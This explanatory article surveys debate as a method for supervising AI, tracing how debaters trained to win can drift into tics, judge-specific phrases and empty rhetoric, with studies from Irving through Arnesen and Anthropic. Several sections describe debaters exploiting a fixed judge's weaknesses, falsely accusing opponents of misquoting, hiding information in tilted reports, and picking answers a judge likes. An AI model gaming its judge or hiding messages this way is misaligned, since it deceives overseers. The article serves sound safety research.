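# Language drift when language models are trained to win debates

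## How debaters are trained and how their language can change

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two language models argue over a question, a judge decides which argued better, and training makes both models more likely to argue in the ways that won. The judge can be a person, but training needs thousands of verdicts and human time is expensive, so training experiments usually use another language model, often one with less ability or information than the debaters.

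A debater receives a reward when the judge sides with it, and that reward doesn't directly depend on whether its English is clear or informative. Debaters might therefore learn to write in ways that win debates but tell a human reader little. Language drift is a change in a model's wording, caused by optimizing for reward, that makes the wording less clear or less informative to people. Researchers disagree about how much debate training causes language drift, and about how much the drift matters if the answers are correct.

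### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer, though their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

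Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first debater says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration for and against both places, and each debater has a reason to steer it toward the weakest point in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

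Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time can settle the problems in the class NP by checking a single answer. By watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. They present this only as an analogy and leave the question of whether human judges are good enough for honesty to win to experiments.

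Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, though readers often take it for a way to use finished ones, by letting two chatbots argue and reading the result. In training, a model debates copies of itself and learns from the results, much as game-playing programs learned Go. This is called self-play. Since both sides run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the opponent improves as fast as the debater. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

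In their one machine-learning experiment, the judge was an image classifier trained beforehand and then held fixed. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels the players chose. The players did not use language, so the experiment could not provide evidence about language drift.

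### Hidden stories and lone consultants

Testing debate in language requires questions with known answers that the judge cannot work out alone. Many experiments take theirs from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from long English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its 6,737 multiple-choice questions come from writers who had read the whole text. Half of them form a hard subset, for which a keyword search is rarely enough. Most readers with only 45 seconds to search the text got these questions wrong, while readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer.

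*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned these questions into debates by hiding the story from the judge. Both debaters read the story, while the judge saw only two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations that the software verified as exact. Debaters could therefore misrepresent what a passage meant but could not invent its wording. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The experimenters also assigned the sides, so one debater always defended a wrong answer. In the original game, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers so that nobody would have to lie.

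The same study introduced the standard comparison condition, consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, tries to convince the judge with no opponent. Half the time, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this training teaches a model to sound truthful. People filled every role in the study, many of them competitive debaters from New York University, and judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies.

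In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the debaters answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these two differences with extra conditions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultancy for each answer separately and the experimenters average the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together, but neither speaker has seen the other's, so they cannot reply to each other as debaters do.

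Some later experiments do not assign sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer model writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic model may agree or disagree with it. This format also makes it possible to measure proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides.

### One training step

Arnesen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, as their debater. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned to give realistic probabilities and then left unchanged. The judge was the more capable model, but only the debater could read the story.

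Each debater gives two speeches. The program picks one side as the learner, and the model writes two alternative speeches on each of the learner's turns. The debate splits at each of these points, so two turns produce four endings. For each ending, the judge reads the debate and gives its confidence in the learner's answer. A speech's reward is the average confidence over the endings that follow from it.

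Suppose one opening speech leads to endings in which the judge is 80% and 60% confident, and the alternative leads to 55% and 45%. The rewards are 0.70 and 0.50. Arnesen and colleagues turn the difference into a target probability that the first speech is the better one, using the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(7 × (0.70 − 0.50)) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80

The 7 is a constant that sets how sharply the target responds to a gap in reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights until the model's own preference between the two speeches matches the target. That preference is

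σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

where y₁ and y₂ are the speeches, π is the probability that the current model gives to a speech, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of its starting version. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5. To match a target of 0.80, the model must then shift the odds between the two speeches by a factor of about 16. With β at 1, a factor of about 4 would do, and the model would stay closer to its old way of writing.

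The correct answer to the question appears nowhere in this calculation. Neither does any measure of whether a person could follow the speech.

This procedure is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a stored set of paired outputs. Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs, trained on them, then collected the same number from the improved model and trained again. Full reinforcement learning updates the model more often, after each batch of debates. Each update uses the judge's verdicts to make the wording of winning speeches more probable and that of losing speeches less probable, and the updated model then produces the next batch. Phrasing that wins slightly more often can become more common with each batch, until the model writes in a way that its starting version almost never would have. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training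 a large model this way to debate mathematics problems before a fixed model judge.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes N speeches, a judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes into the debate. Each speech is one the unmodified model might occasionally write, which limits how strange the wording can become, although a larger N allows stranger wording. Selection alone still makes debaters more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters kept gaining skill as N increased, and they gained more than debaters that criticized and rewrote their own drafts.

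### Where the idea of language drift comes from

Language drift was a concern before language models were trained to debate. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents at Facebook to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to score more points when bargaining with another agent. When both agents learned at the same time, their messages moved away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed while training the other, and added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

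The trained agent could still converse with people, but its scores improved only against the imitation-only agent. There it averaged 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for a second imitation-only agent. Against people it scored 4.3, slightly below the imitation-only agent's 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues caution that when an agent's wording becomes less typical of people, it may reflect a different strategy about what to say rather than worse language. The same caution applies to debaters.

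Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used the term "language drift" and measured the effect in translation. One model translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the models were rewarded only for the German. Both translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Adding a reward for fluent English recovered much of the loss, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In the paper's example, a speaker who means "2 elephants and 1 lion" produces a flawless sentence about democracy.

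*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three types. In its experiments, a speaker described one of two pictures and a listener had to pick the right one. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency; one speaker's message was little more than the word "camping" repeated. Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but the speaker and listener take it to mean something that a person would not. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on communication between artificial agents, uses the same three types.

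The speaker's use of the sentence "Mike has a hat" is an example of pragmatic drift. The sentence was true of both pictures, so a human listener could only guess which one the speaker meant, but the trained listener chose correctly because the two agents had developed a private convention while learning together. This happened even though the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. When more parts of both agents were trained, the trained listener chose correctly 96% of the time and human listeners 88%.

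A debate judge normally stays fixed, so it cannot join in such a convention, but debaters can still adapt to the judge. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers against a fixed listener, one speaker succeeded 93% of the time with that listener and 86% with people. Another succeeded 80% of the time with the listener and 68% with people, though the gap for their best method was only one percentage point. The incentives also differ, because the speaker and listener in the picture game share a goal, while a debater defending a wrong answer gains when the judge misunderstands.

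### Four changes in a debater's language

For debates, it helps to classify language drift a little differently, by what a human reader would notice. In an invented story, a captain abandons her ship. A debater must argue that she left because of a fuel leak. A clear and informative speech would be: "She left because of the leak; that morning she wrote in her log that the tank would be dry by noon." The drifted versions below are also invented.

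In the crudest change, debaters stop writing readable sentences, as in "Captain leave leak fuel, quote log dry, dry so A, A hold." This corresponds to structural drift. It destroys legibility, the ease with which a person can follow and check an argument, and is obvious to anyone who opens a transcript.

Rhetorical tics are stock phrases that a debater repeats in speech after speech, whatever the question. An example is "Let us be absolutely clear: the text explicitly and undeniably establishes that the captain left because of the leak." The sentence is grammatical and its claim may be true, but the intensifiers add no evidence. A judge that mistakes confidence for proof will still reward them, and under a word limit they take space from more useful material.

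A debater can also learn phrasings that work on only one judge, such as "Assessment complete: Answer A satisfies all verification criteria and is the supported option." The judge used in training happens to become more confident when it reads words that resemble a finished evaluation, but a person learns nothing from the sentence, and a different model might ignore it. This is related to pragmatic drift, but one-sided. It is also a form of judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors rather than through better answers or arguments. Such a phrase can look like an ordinary verbal habit, and only switching to another judge reveals that its effect was specific to the first.

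The hardest kind of drift to spot is fluent, persuasive language that contains no information, such as "A captain who had given her life to that ship would never have left it for anything less than a danger she could not repair." The sentence is normal English, and it may well move a human judge as much as a model. But a debater could have written it without reading the story, and with small changes it would support the other side.

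### Why win rate cannot tell these from better arguing

Win rate is how often the judge sides with a debater. A model playing an exact copy of itself wins half the time by definition, so experimenters measure progress against other versions. Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament among versions saved at different points in training, with every question debated twice so that the debaters could swap sides. A rising win rate here means that later versions are better at persuading the judge. They might be choosing better quotations from the story or using a more impressive tone, and training rewards either equally.

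Judge accuracy, how often the verdict matches the known correct answer, helps separate them. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time when two copies of an untrained debater argue. Training then teaches the debater a phrase that adds the same credibility to whichever side uses it. The trained version will beat the untrained one in most debates. But when two trained copies debate, both use the phrase, its effects cancel, and the judge is still right about 70% of the time. More generally, Arnesen and colleagues argue that a trick that works equally well for true and false claims should not improve accuracy.

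Win rates rose with both kinds of training, but judge accuracy rose only with debate training, so win rates alone don't show whether training helped the judge. Over training, the debaters' win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultants went from winning 36% of verdicts to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal language drift. It can stay level while every speech fills up with verbal tics, and it can rise because of wording that informs the model judge but not people. Automatic fluency checks catch broken grammar but miss drift in well-written text. In the picture game, the speaker's choice of "Mike has a hat" passed all these checks because a person had written the sentence, it was true, and the model listener picked the right picture. The failure showed only when human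 listeners had to guess the picture.

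## The view that an opponent keeps arguments informative

A consultant, meaning a model that argues to a judge without an opponent, can fill a speech with confident, empty sentences with little risk, because nobody else has a reason to point them out. In a debate, the opponent can win by pointing them out. If the judge responds to these corrections, debaters who use empty sentences lose, and training makes such sentences rarer. Supporters of debate therefore expect debate training to cause less language drift than training a model to persuade alone.

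### Why evidence should beat bluster

In a debate about the invented story of the captain who abandoned her ship, suppose the debater defending the fuel leak writes only that such a captain would never have left without good reason. Without an opponent's reply, the judge has to decide whether to trust that claim. An opponent can point out that the debater quoted nothing from the story, and can quote a line in which the captain receives an order to leave. The debater would have done better to quote the log entry about the tank. Over thousands of debates, training should make debaters more likely to quote evidence like this and less likely to rely on unsupported claims.

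Self-play adds to the pressure to keep arguments informative. The model debates a copy of itself, so if it picks up an empty phrase, it soon faces the same phrase from its opponent, and any reply that makes the phrase backfire earns a reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. They hoped honest debaters would then convince the judge with subtle points that the other side had missed, "rather than misleading salesmanship".

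The rules can make weak claims easier to punish. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas people in competitive debates have to answer all of them. Judges can also vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues point out that if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters under this rule would never lie. But human judges may find such rules hard to follow. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who learns that a debater's minor point was misleading may still believe the same debater's more emotional point.

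Irving and colleagues illustrated the idea with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see, and each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says it is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the dispute is about a single pixel that the honest debater can reveal. When Irving and colleagues played the game, they found lying extremely difficult against an opponent who knew how to play, but they didn't test this formally.

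This argument depends on some facts that neither side can fake, such as the revealed pixel in the photograph game. The rules must also allow the evidence that a rebuttal needs. In the machine-learning experiment with handwritten digits, most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Liars also did better when they could change their story. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% accurate otherwise.

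### Training debaters at New York University

The main evidence that this works in language comes from Arnesen and colleagues. They took questions from the hard half of QuALITY, and the false answer in each debate was the one the dataset's annotators had marked as most tempting. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech.

The debaters began as a version of Llama-3-8B that could process a whole story at once. In the imitation stage, Arnesen and colleagues trained them on 2,574 speeches, 564 from debates between people and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo. Each GPT-4-Turbo speech had been selected for persuasiveness from 32 candidates. The "untrained" debater in their comparisons had therefore already learned from these speeches, and the changes measured afterwards exclude whatever it picked up from them.

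The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was trained on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using the verdicts and confidence levels of the people who had judged them. The training was partly meant to stop it agreeing too readily. Beforehand, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as genuine or not found, and the judge's instructions explained these marks.

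Because each debate branched wherever the learner spoke, it gave three pairs of speeches to learn from, and each round of training added two debates on each of 1,252 questions. The modified form of DPO makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = H(P, P_θ) + α × S(y_w)

P is the target probability that one speech in a pair is better than the other, which comes from the gap in their rewards. The constant that sharpens this target was 10 for consultants, compared with 7 for debaters. P_θ is the model's own preference between the two speeches, where θ stands for the model's weights. H is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the two probabilities:

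H(P, P_θ) = −P × log(P_θ) − (1 − P) × log(1 − P_θ)

Suppose the target P is 0.80. Before training, the model has no preference beyond that of its starting version, so P_θ is 0.50 and H is 0.69. H falls to its minimum of 0.50 when P_θ reaches 0.80, then rises to 0.64 if P_θ reaches 0.95. Standard DPO has no such stopping point, because it sets the target for the better speech to 1 even if the judge barely preferred it. Under the modified version, a phrase that raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 62% produces a target of only 0.53. This weakens the pull toward wording that gives a tiny advantage, though many small pulls in the same direction can still add up. In a comparison after one round of training, debaters trained on the judge's exact confidence also won more often than those trained with standard DPO.

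In the last term of the loss, y_w is the speech with the higher reward, and S is an ordinary imitation loss that falls as the model makes that speech more probable. The rest of the loss depends only on the ratio of the two speeches' probabilities, so training could reduce it while making both speeches less probable and shifting the model toward wording that the judge had never scored. The imitation term, whose weight α was 0.005, discourages this shift.

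For the second round, Arnesen and colleagues combined all the pairs and started again from the imitation-trained model instead of continuing from the first round's debater. The final debater therefore had a modest amount of training, with only one run after it learned to imitate earlier debates.

### More quotation and a second judge

Arnesen and colleagues tested versions saved during the second round on 433 questions that the debaters had not seen in training. Judge accuracy rose 4 points with debate training, a change very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The final debater won 82.5% of debates against the imitation-trained version it started from.

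Arnesen and colleagues counted quotations to find out what the debaters had learned. The final debater quoted 96% more words than its starting version. The final consultant quoted 70% less than its starting version, although speeches varied so much that this drop was barely statistically significant. Consultants were instructed to present new material, yet 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

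Arnesen and colleagues then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They conclude that debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned features that happened to convince one judge. They suggest that having a rival discourages empty assertion because an unsupported speech looks weaker next to a well-supported one.

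These measures fit the view that an opponent keeps arguments informative, but they have other possible explanations. Genuine quotations were marked for the judge, which may simply have favored speeches with more of them. Debaters would then have learned to quote more whether or not the passages mattered. Judge accuracy could still have risen, because software ensured that the marked quotations came from the story. Even indiscriminate quoting would therefore give the judge some true information, and the side with the right answer will usually have better passages to quote. In a debate about a mathematical proof or a policy, where no software can check the key claims, the same habit might help the judge much less.

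The decline in how much the consultants quoted is also hard to interpret. In one printed example, the trained consultant puts passages in ordinary quotation marks and labels them "Quote 1" and "Quote 2", without the special marks that the software added to verified quotations. If the researchers counted only marked quotations, they would have missed these. The unmarked quotations still didn't help the judge, who was told to trust only marked ones, but the consultant may have changed how it formatted evidence more than how much it presented.

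The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a small number of saved versions of one model, most of them stronger than the version before. If both judges generally favor the stronger versions, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about many individual debates. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If win rates rose from 31% to 67% under one judge and from 45% to 55% under the other, the correlation could still be 1, even though much of the gain did not transfer. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share preferences that another company's model, or a person, would not have.

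The lower correlation for consultants could also have a cause other than learned tricks. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with most consultants before it was tuned, and GPT-4o had no such tuning. If GPT-4o also sided with nearly every consultant, its verdicts would differ little between stronger and weaker consultants, and that alone would lower the correlation.

No human judge decided a debate between the trained models. The judge was a model trained on human verdicts, which is some reason to think people would agree with it. But the people who gave those verdicts had read speeches by other debaters, before any model had trained against this judge. Arnesen and colleagues did read transcripts themselves, and they published debates on two randomly chosen questions.

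### What the trained debaters wrote

One of these debates is about what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend. The trained debater arguing that he wanted to live with her for a while opens by quoting a proposal the man had rehearsed, including the line "Will you be provisionally mine?" This tells a reader who has never seen the story something useful. Llama-3-8B without debate training opens with "Ladies and gentlemen", quotes nothing, and argues from the man's panic over a broken elevator. Most of this improvement came from the imitation stage, after which the model already quoted the same line. Self-play training then made the quotation longer.

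Other quotations add little. The trained debater arguing for a permanent marriage quotes a long passage in which the man kicks the elevator door. The debater presents this as proof of his commitment to marriage and quotes the passage again in its second speech. Passages like this count toward the 96% increase in quoted words as much as the proposal does.

The rebuttals in this debate are worse than the quotations. The debater arguing for living together has learned to produce something that looks like a rebuttal without finding a mistake to rebut. It accuses its opponent of quoting a sentence that is not in the story, then gives the same sentence as the real one. In its opening speech, before it could have read anything by its opponent, it labels two genuine passages as the opponent's false quotations.

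The other published debate is about how often two characters meet. The trained debaters argue for opposite answers, "once" and "twice", and both call the story "clear and unambiguous". The debater arguing for "twice" spends its whole second speech claiming to have provided quotations, without providing any new ones. These rhetorical tics survived training with an opponent. When both sides use the same phrase, its effects largely cancel, so the tics are compatible with the rise in judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues did not count the tics, and two debates can't show how common they were. Still, they suggest that training with an opponent removes a phrase only if attacking it changes the verdict, because a debater gains nothing by attacking a habit that the judge ignores.

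### How much rebuttal contributed

The consultancy conditions help show which features of debate made the judge more accurate. In the table below, the easier questions are the 66% on which the imitation-trained debater chose the right answer when it could pick a side.

| What the judge read | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy: speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
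| Ensembled consultancy: each side scored separately, then averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy: both sides together, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate: both sides together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but double consultancy beat single consultancy by 7. Of those 7 points, 4 came from scoring a case for each answer and 3 came from letting the judge read both cases together. In the story of the captain, one consultant might quote the log entry about the tank while the other finds only a vague remark about the weather. A judge who sees both can compare the evidence even if neither consultant criticizes the other.

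That leaves debate with a 2-point advantage over double consultancy, and slightly more on the harder questions. Even this may have little to do with debaters replying to each other, because the two conditions also used different models. The debate models were trained against an opponent, while the double consultancy models were trained to persuade a judge without one.

Arnesen and colleagues separated these explanations by training another set of models to give only one speech each. Neither side could reply to the other, yet the judge was as accurate as in two-turn debates. They note that two other research groups had found the same when they compared debates of different lengths. Either the debaters' second speeches contained little real rebuttal, or the judge did not benefit from it. The false accusations in the published transcript suggest that poor rebuttals were at least part of the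 reason.

The one-turn models also provide the clearest evidence that an opponent matters. With one speech per side, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the models' training differs. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every saved debater than with every saved consultant. These differences were statistically significant except in the comparisons with the final consultant. Training against an opponent had made the speeches more useful to the judge, even though neither side could respond to the other.

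The benefit seems to come more from competition than from criticism. During training, the judge scores each speech next to a rival's, and a bare assertion loses to a speech with a relevant quotation. This supports a weaker version of the original argument, that a rival makes a debater use whatever the judge scores higher in a direct comparison. Speeches become more informative if the judge favors evidence. But if it favors some empty phrase over evidence, competition will spread the phrase unless a debater can expose it and the judge then marks it down.

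Rebuttal may do more when the debaters are more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a critic's objections when the judge had access to all the information, and found that debate helped only when the critic had a "usable advantage" to offer. On programming problems and visual puzzles, debate raised the judge's F1 score, a measure of how well the judge sorts right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and did not raise it in the other two.

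This may explain why replies had so little effect in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments. Their debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, hiding information from a judge does not weaken its ability to reason. Once the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had the relevant quotations, an 8-billion-parameter debater could add little to its understanding of them. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, by contrast, an extra rebuttal turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

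### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Competition favors informative speeches most reliably when the debater with the right answer has the easier job, which may depend on the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised judge accuracy on both easier and harder questions, but all the questions were about stories the debaters could quote.

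A capable debater could also make an argument too complicated to refute. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater builds a long chain of reasoning with a flaw somewhere in it. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but only be able to guess which step is wrong. This can happen without any visible drift, because each sentence can be clear English. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one proposed remedy, cross-examination. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask it whether a particular statement is true, and bring the answer back to the debate. Without that memory, a dishonest opponent will find it harder to stay consistent with its earlier claims.

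Even a debate that reliably ends in the right verdict leaves debaters some freedom in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. A debater reports a series of probabilities, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. Because the rules tolerate small errors, the debater can tilt each report slightly and still win. The tilts can convey information about a hidden matter unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result concerns numbers, but the same reasoning applies to emphasis and framing, because an opponent has no reason to challenge wording that does not affect who wins.

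Most experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, although a debater that believes the wrong answer is not lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the debaters' beliefs directly. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent. The models, which had no special debate training, then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge.

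All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own position, in both debates and consultancies. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments by the same debater, it usually preferred those that went against the debater's beliefs. It rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds.

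If both findings are right, winning arguments are not always the clearest, so rewarding wins will not necessarily reward clarity. But the judge's own beliefs could explain the first finding more simply. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge's verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. If Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, shared most of the debaters' moral views, a model defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too. A model also rated the arguments for clarity, and it may have mistaken elaborate arguments for clear ones. No person judged the debates or rated the arguments.

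The same experiment casts doubt on a safeguard in the original proposal, which was to let debaters choose their own answers. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without that description, models rarely abandoned their own position. A debater free to choose may therefore pick the answer the judge is most likely to accept.

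The evidence that an opponent helps is better for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while consultancy with the same model did not improve it. The debaters had not trained against any judge, so the result shows that people can benefit from an opponent's arguments before such training could distort them.

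Most of the model judges in that study gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, even when the judges who were right had started out more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges. Debate may therefore favor the right answer with some judges but not others, and debate training usually relies on a single model to decide which arguments to reward.

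## The view that debaters learn the weaknesses of their judge

Debate training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Supporters of debate expect evidence to persuade it most, because an opponent can expose a speech that has none. Skeptics answer that the judge is usually a flawed language model that normally stays the same throughout training, so the debaters get thousands of chances to find out which words it favors. They expect debaters to learn the judge's weaknesses, and they think an opponent won't prevent this because it will learn them too.

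### What the verdict rewards

The argument is easiest to follow for a single phrase. Suppose one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and the probability that the judge picks the correct answer is

σ(m + t − f)

where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far the rest of the debate favors the correct answer. The phrase adds t when the debater with the correct answer uses it, and takes away f when the debater with the wrong answer uses it. Debaters defend each kind of answer half the time, so training makes the phrase more common if the average of t and f is above zero. Judge accuracy, however, depends on the difference between t and f. The invented numbers below set m at 0.85.

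| What both debaters learn to write | t | f | Judge picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| An intensifier, such as "undeniably" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% |
| A relevant quotation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 79% |
| A phrase that helps only wrong answers | 0 | 0.5 | 59% |

Training reinforces all three habits. Supporters of debate expect debaters to learn mostly habits like the quotation. Skeptics reply that the reward favors the quotation over the other two only because it happens to persuade this judge slightly more.

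A judge's weaknesses are easier to exploit when the judge is fixed. A person who met the same dramatic opening in fifty debates would grow tired or suspicious of it, but a model judge with fixed weights and no memory of earlier debates responds to it the same way every time, so a phrase that works once keeps working. Debaters therefore have time to find even small weaknesses and build their style around them.

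An opponent can expose such a phrase or copy it. Exposing it uses up words and works only if the judge then marks the phrase down, whereas copying it works whenever the original phrase does. In self-play, copying is almost automatic because both debaters are the same model. Debaters can also learn to fake such exposure. Arnesen and colleagues' debater, for example, falsely accused its opponent of misquoting, an accusation that can be used in any debate regardless of which side is right.

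### An opening line for wrong answers

The last row of the table resembles a real case. In autumn 2023 Anthropic reported on training versions of its model Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. In early runs the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by saying that the other answer might appear correct "at first glance" but that a closer look favored its own. The judge strongly favored arguments that used this formula. Because the debater used it to defend wrong answers, its effect would not cancel out when both sides were equally well trained.

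Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models did not engage with each other's points, so in these runs each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Neither could object to what its opponent wrote, and each could only try to answer objections it imagined. Arnesen and colleagues later found that this kind of competition, with no replies, can still make speeches more informative, but the opening formula shows that it can also leave room for a trick.

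The reward was the difference between two of the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

reward for A = z_A − z_B

The debater arguing for B received the same number with the opposite sign. That number is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to A. Moving the judge from 50% to 60% confidence raises a debater's reward by about 0.4, while moving it from 99% to 99.9% raises it by about 2.3. A debater can therefore gain a lot from wording that makes a convinced judge even more certain. Anthropic at first added a second reward from a preference model, which scores text by how much people would probably like it. Later experiments without that reward gave similar results.

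Anthropic then began training the judge alongside the debater, using some of the 1,586 training questions to teach it to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. After that, the opening formula was no longer a problem. This is likely because a judge trained on correct answers learns to vote against a formula that appears mostly in front of wrong ones. A fixed judge cannot learn this, and a judge can only be trained this way on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

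Training made the debaters more persuasive, with later versions beating earlier ones, and picking the most convincing of several arguments added to the gain. Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same answer key but shown only the questions and answer choices stayed at about 67%, so the arguments were useful.

However, the judge was also learning as accuracy rose, so the rise is weak evidence about the debaters. When Anthropic compared weaker and stronger pairs of debaters in front of the same judge, the stronger pairs did not make the judge much more accurate. The update suggests that the models of the time were probably not capable enough to produce this effect. Judge accuracy fell sharply when the two debaters differed in strength, though it fell less for the judge with the most training. The skeptical view predicts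 this drop, because training had taught the debaters to win, and they could use the extra skill to argue for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

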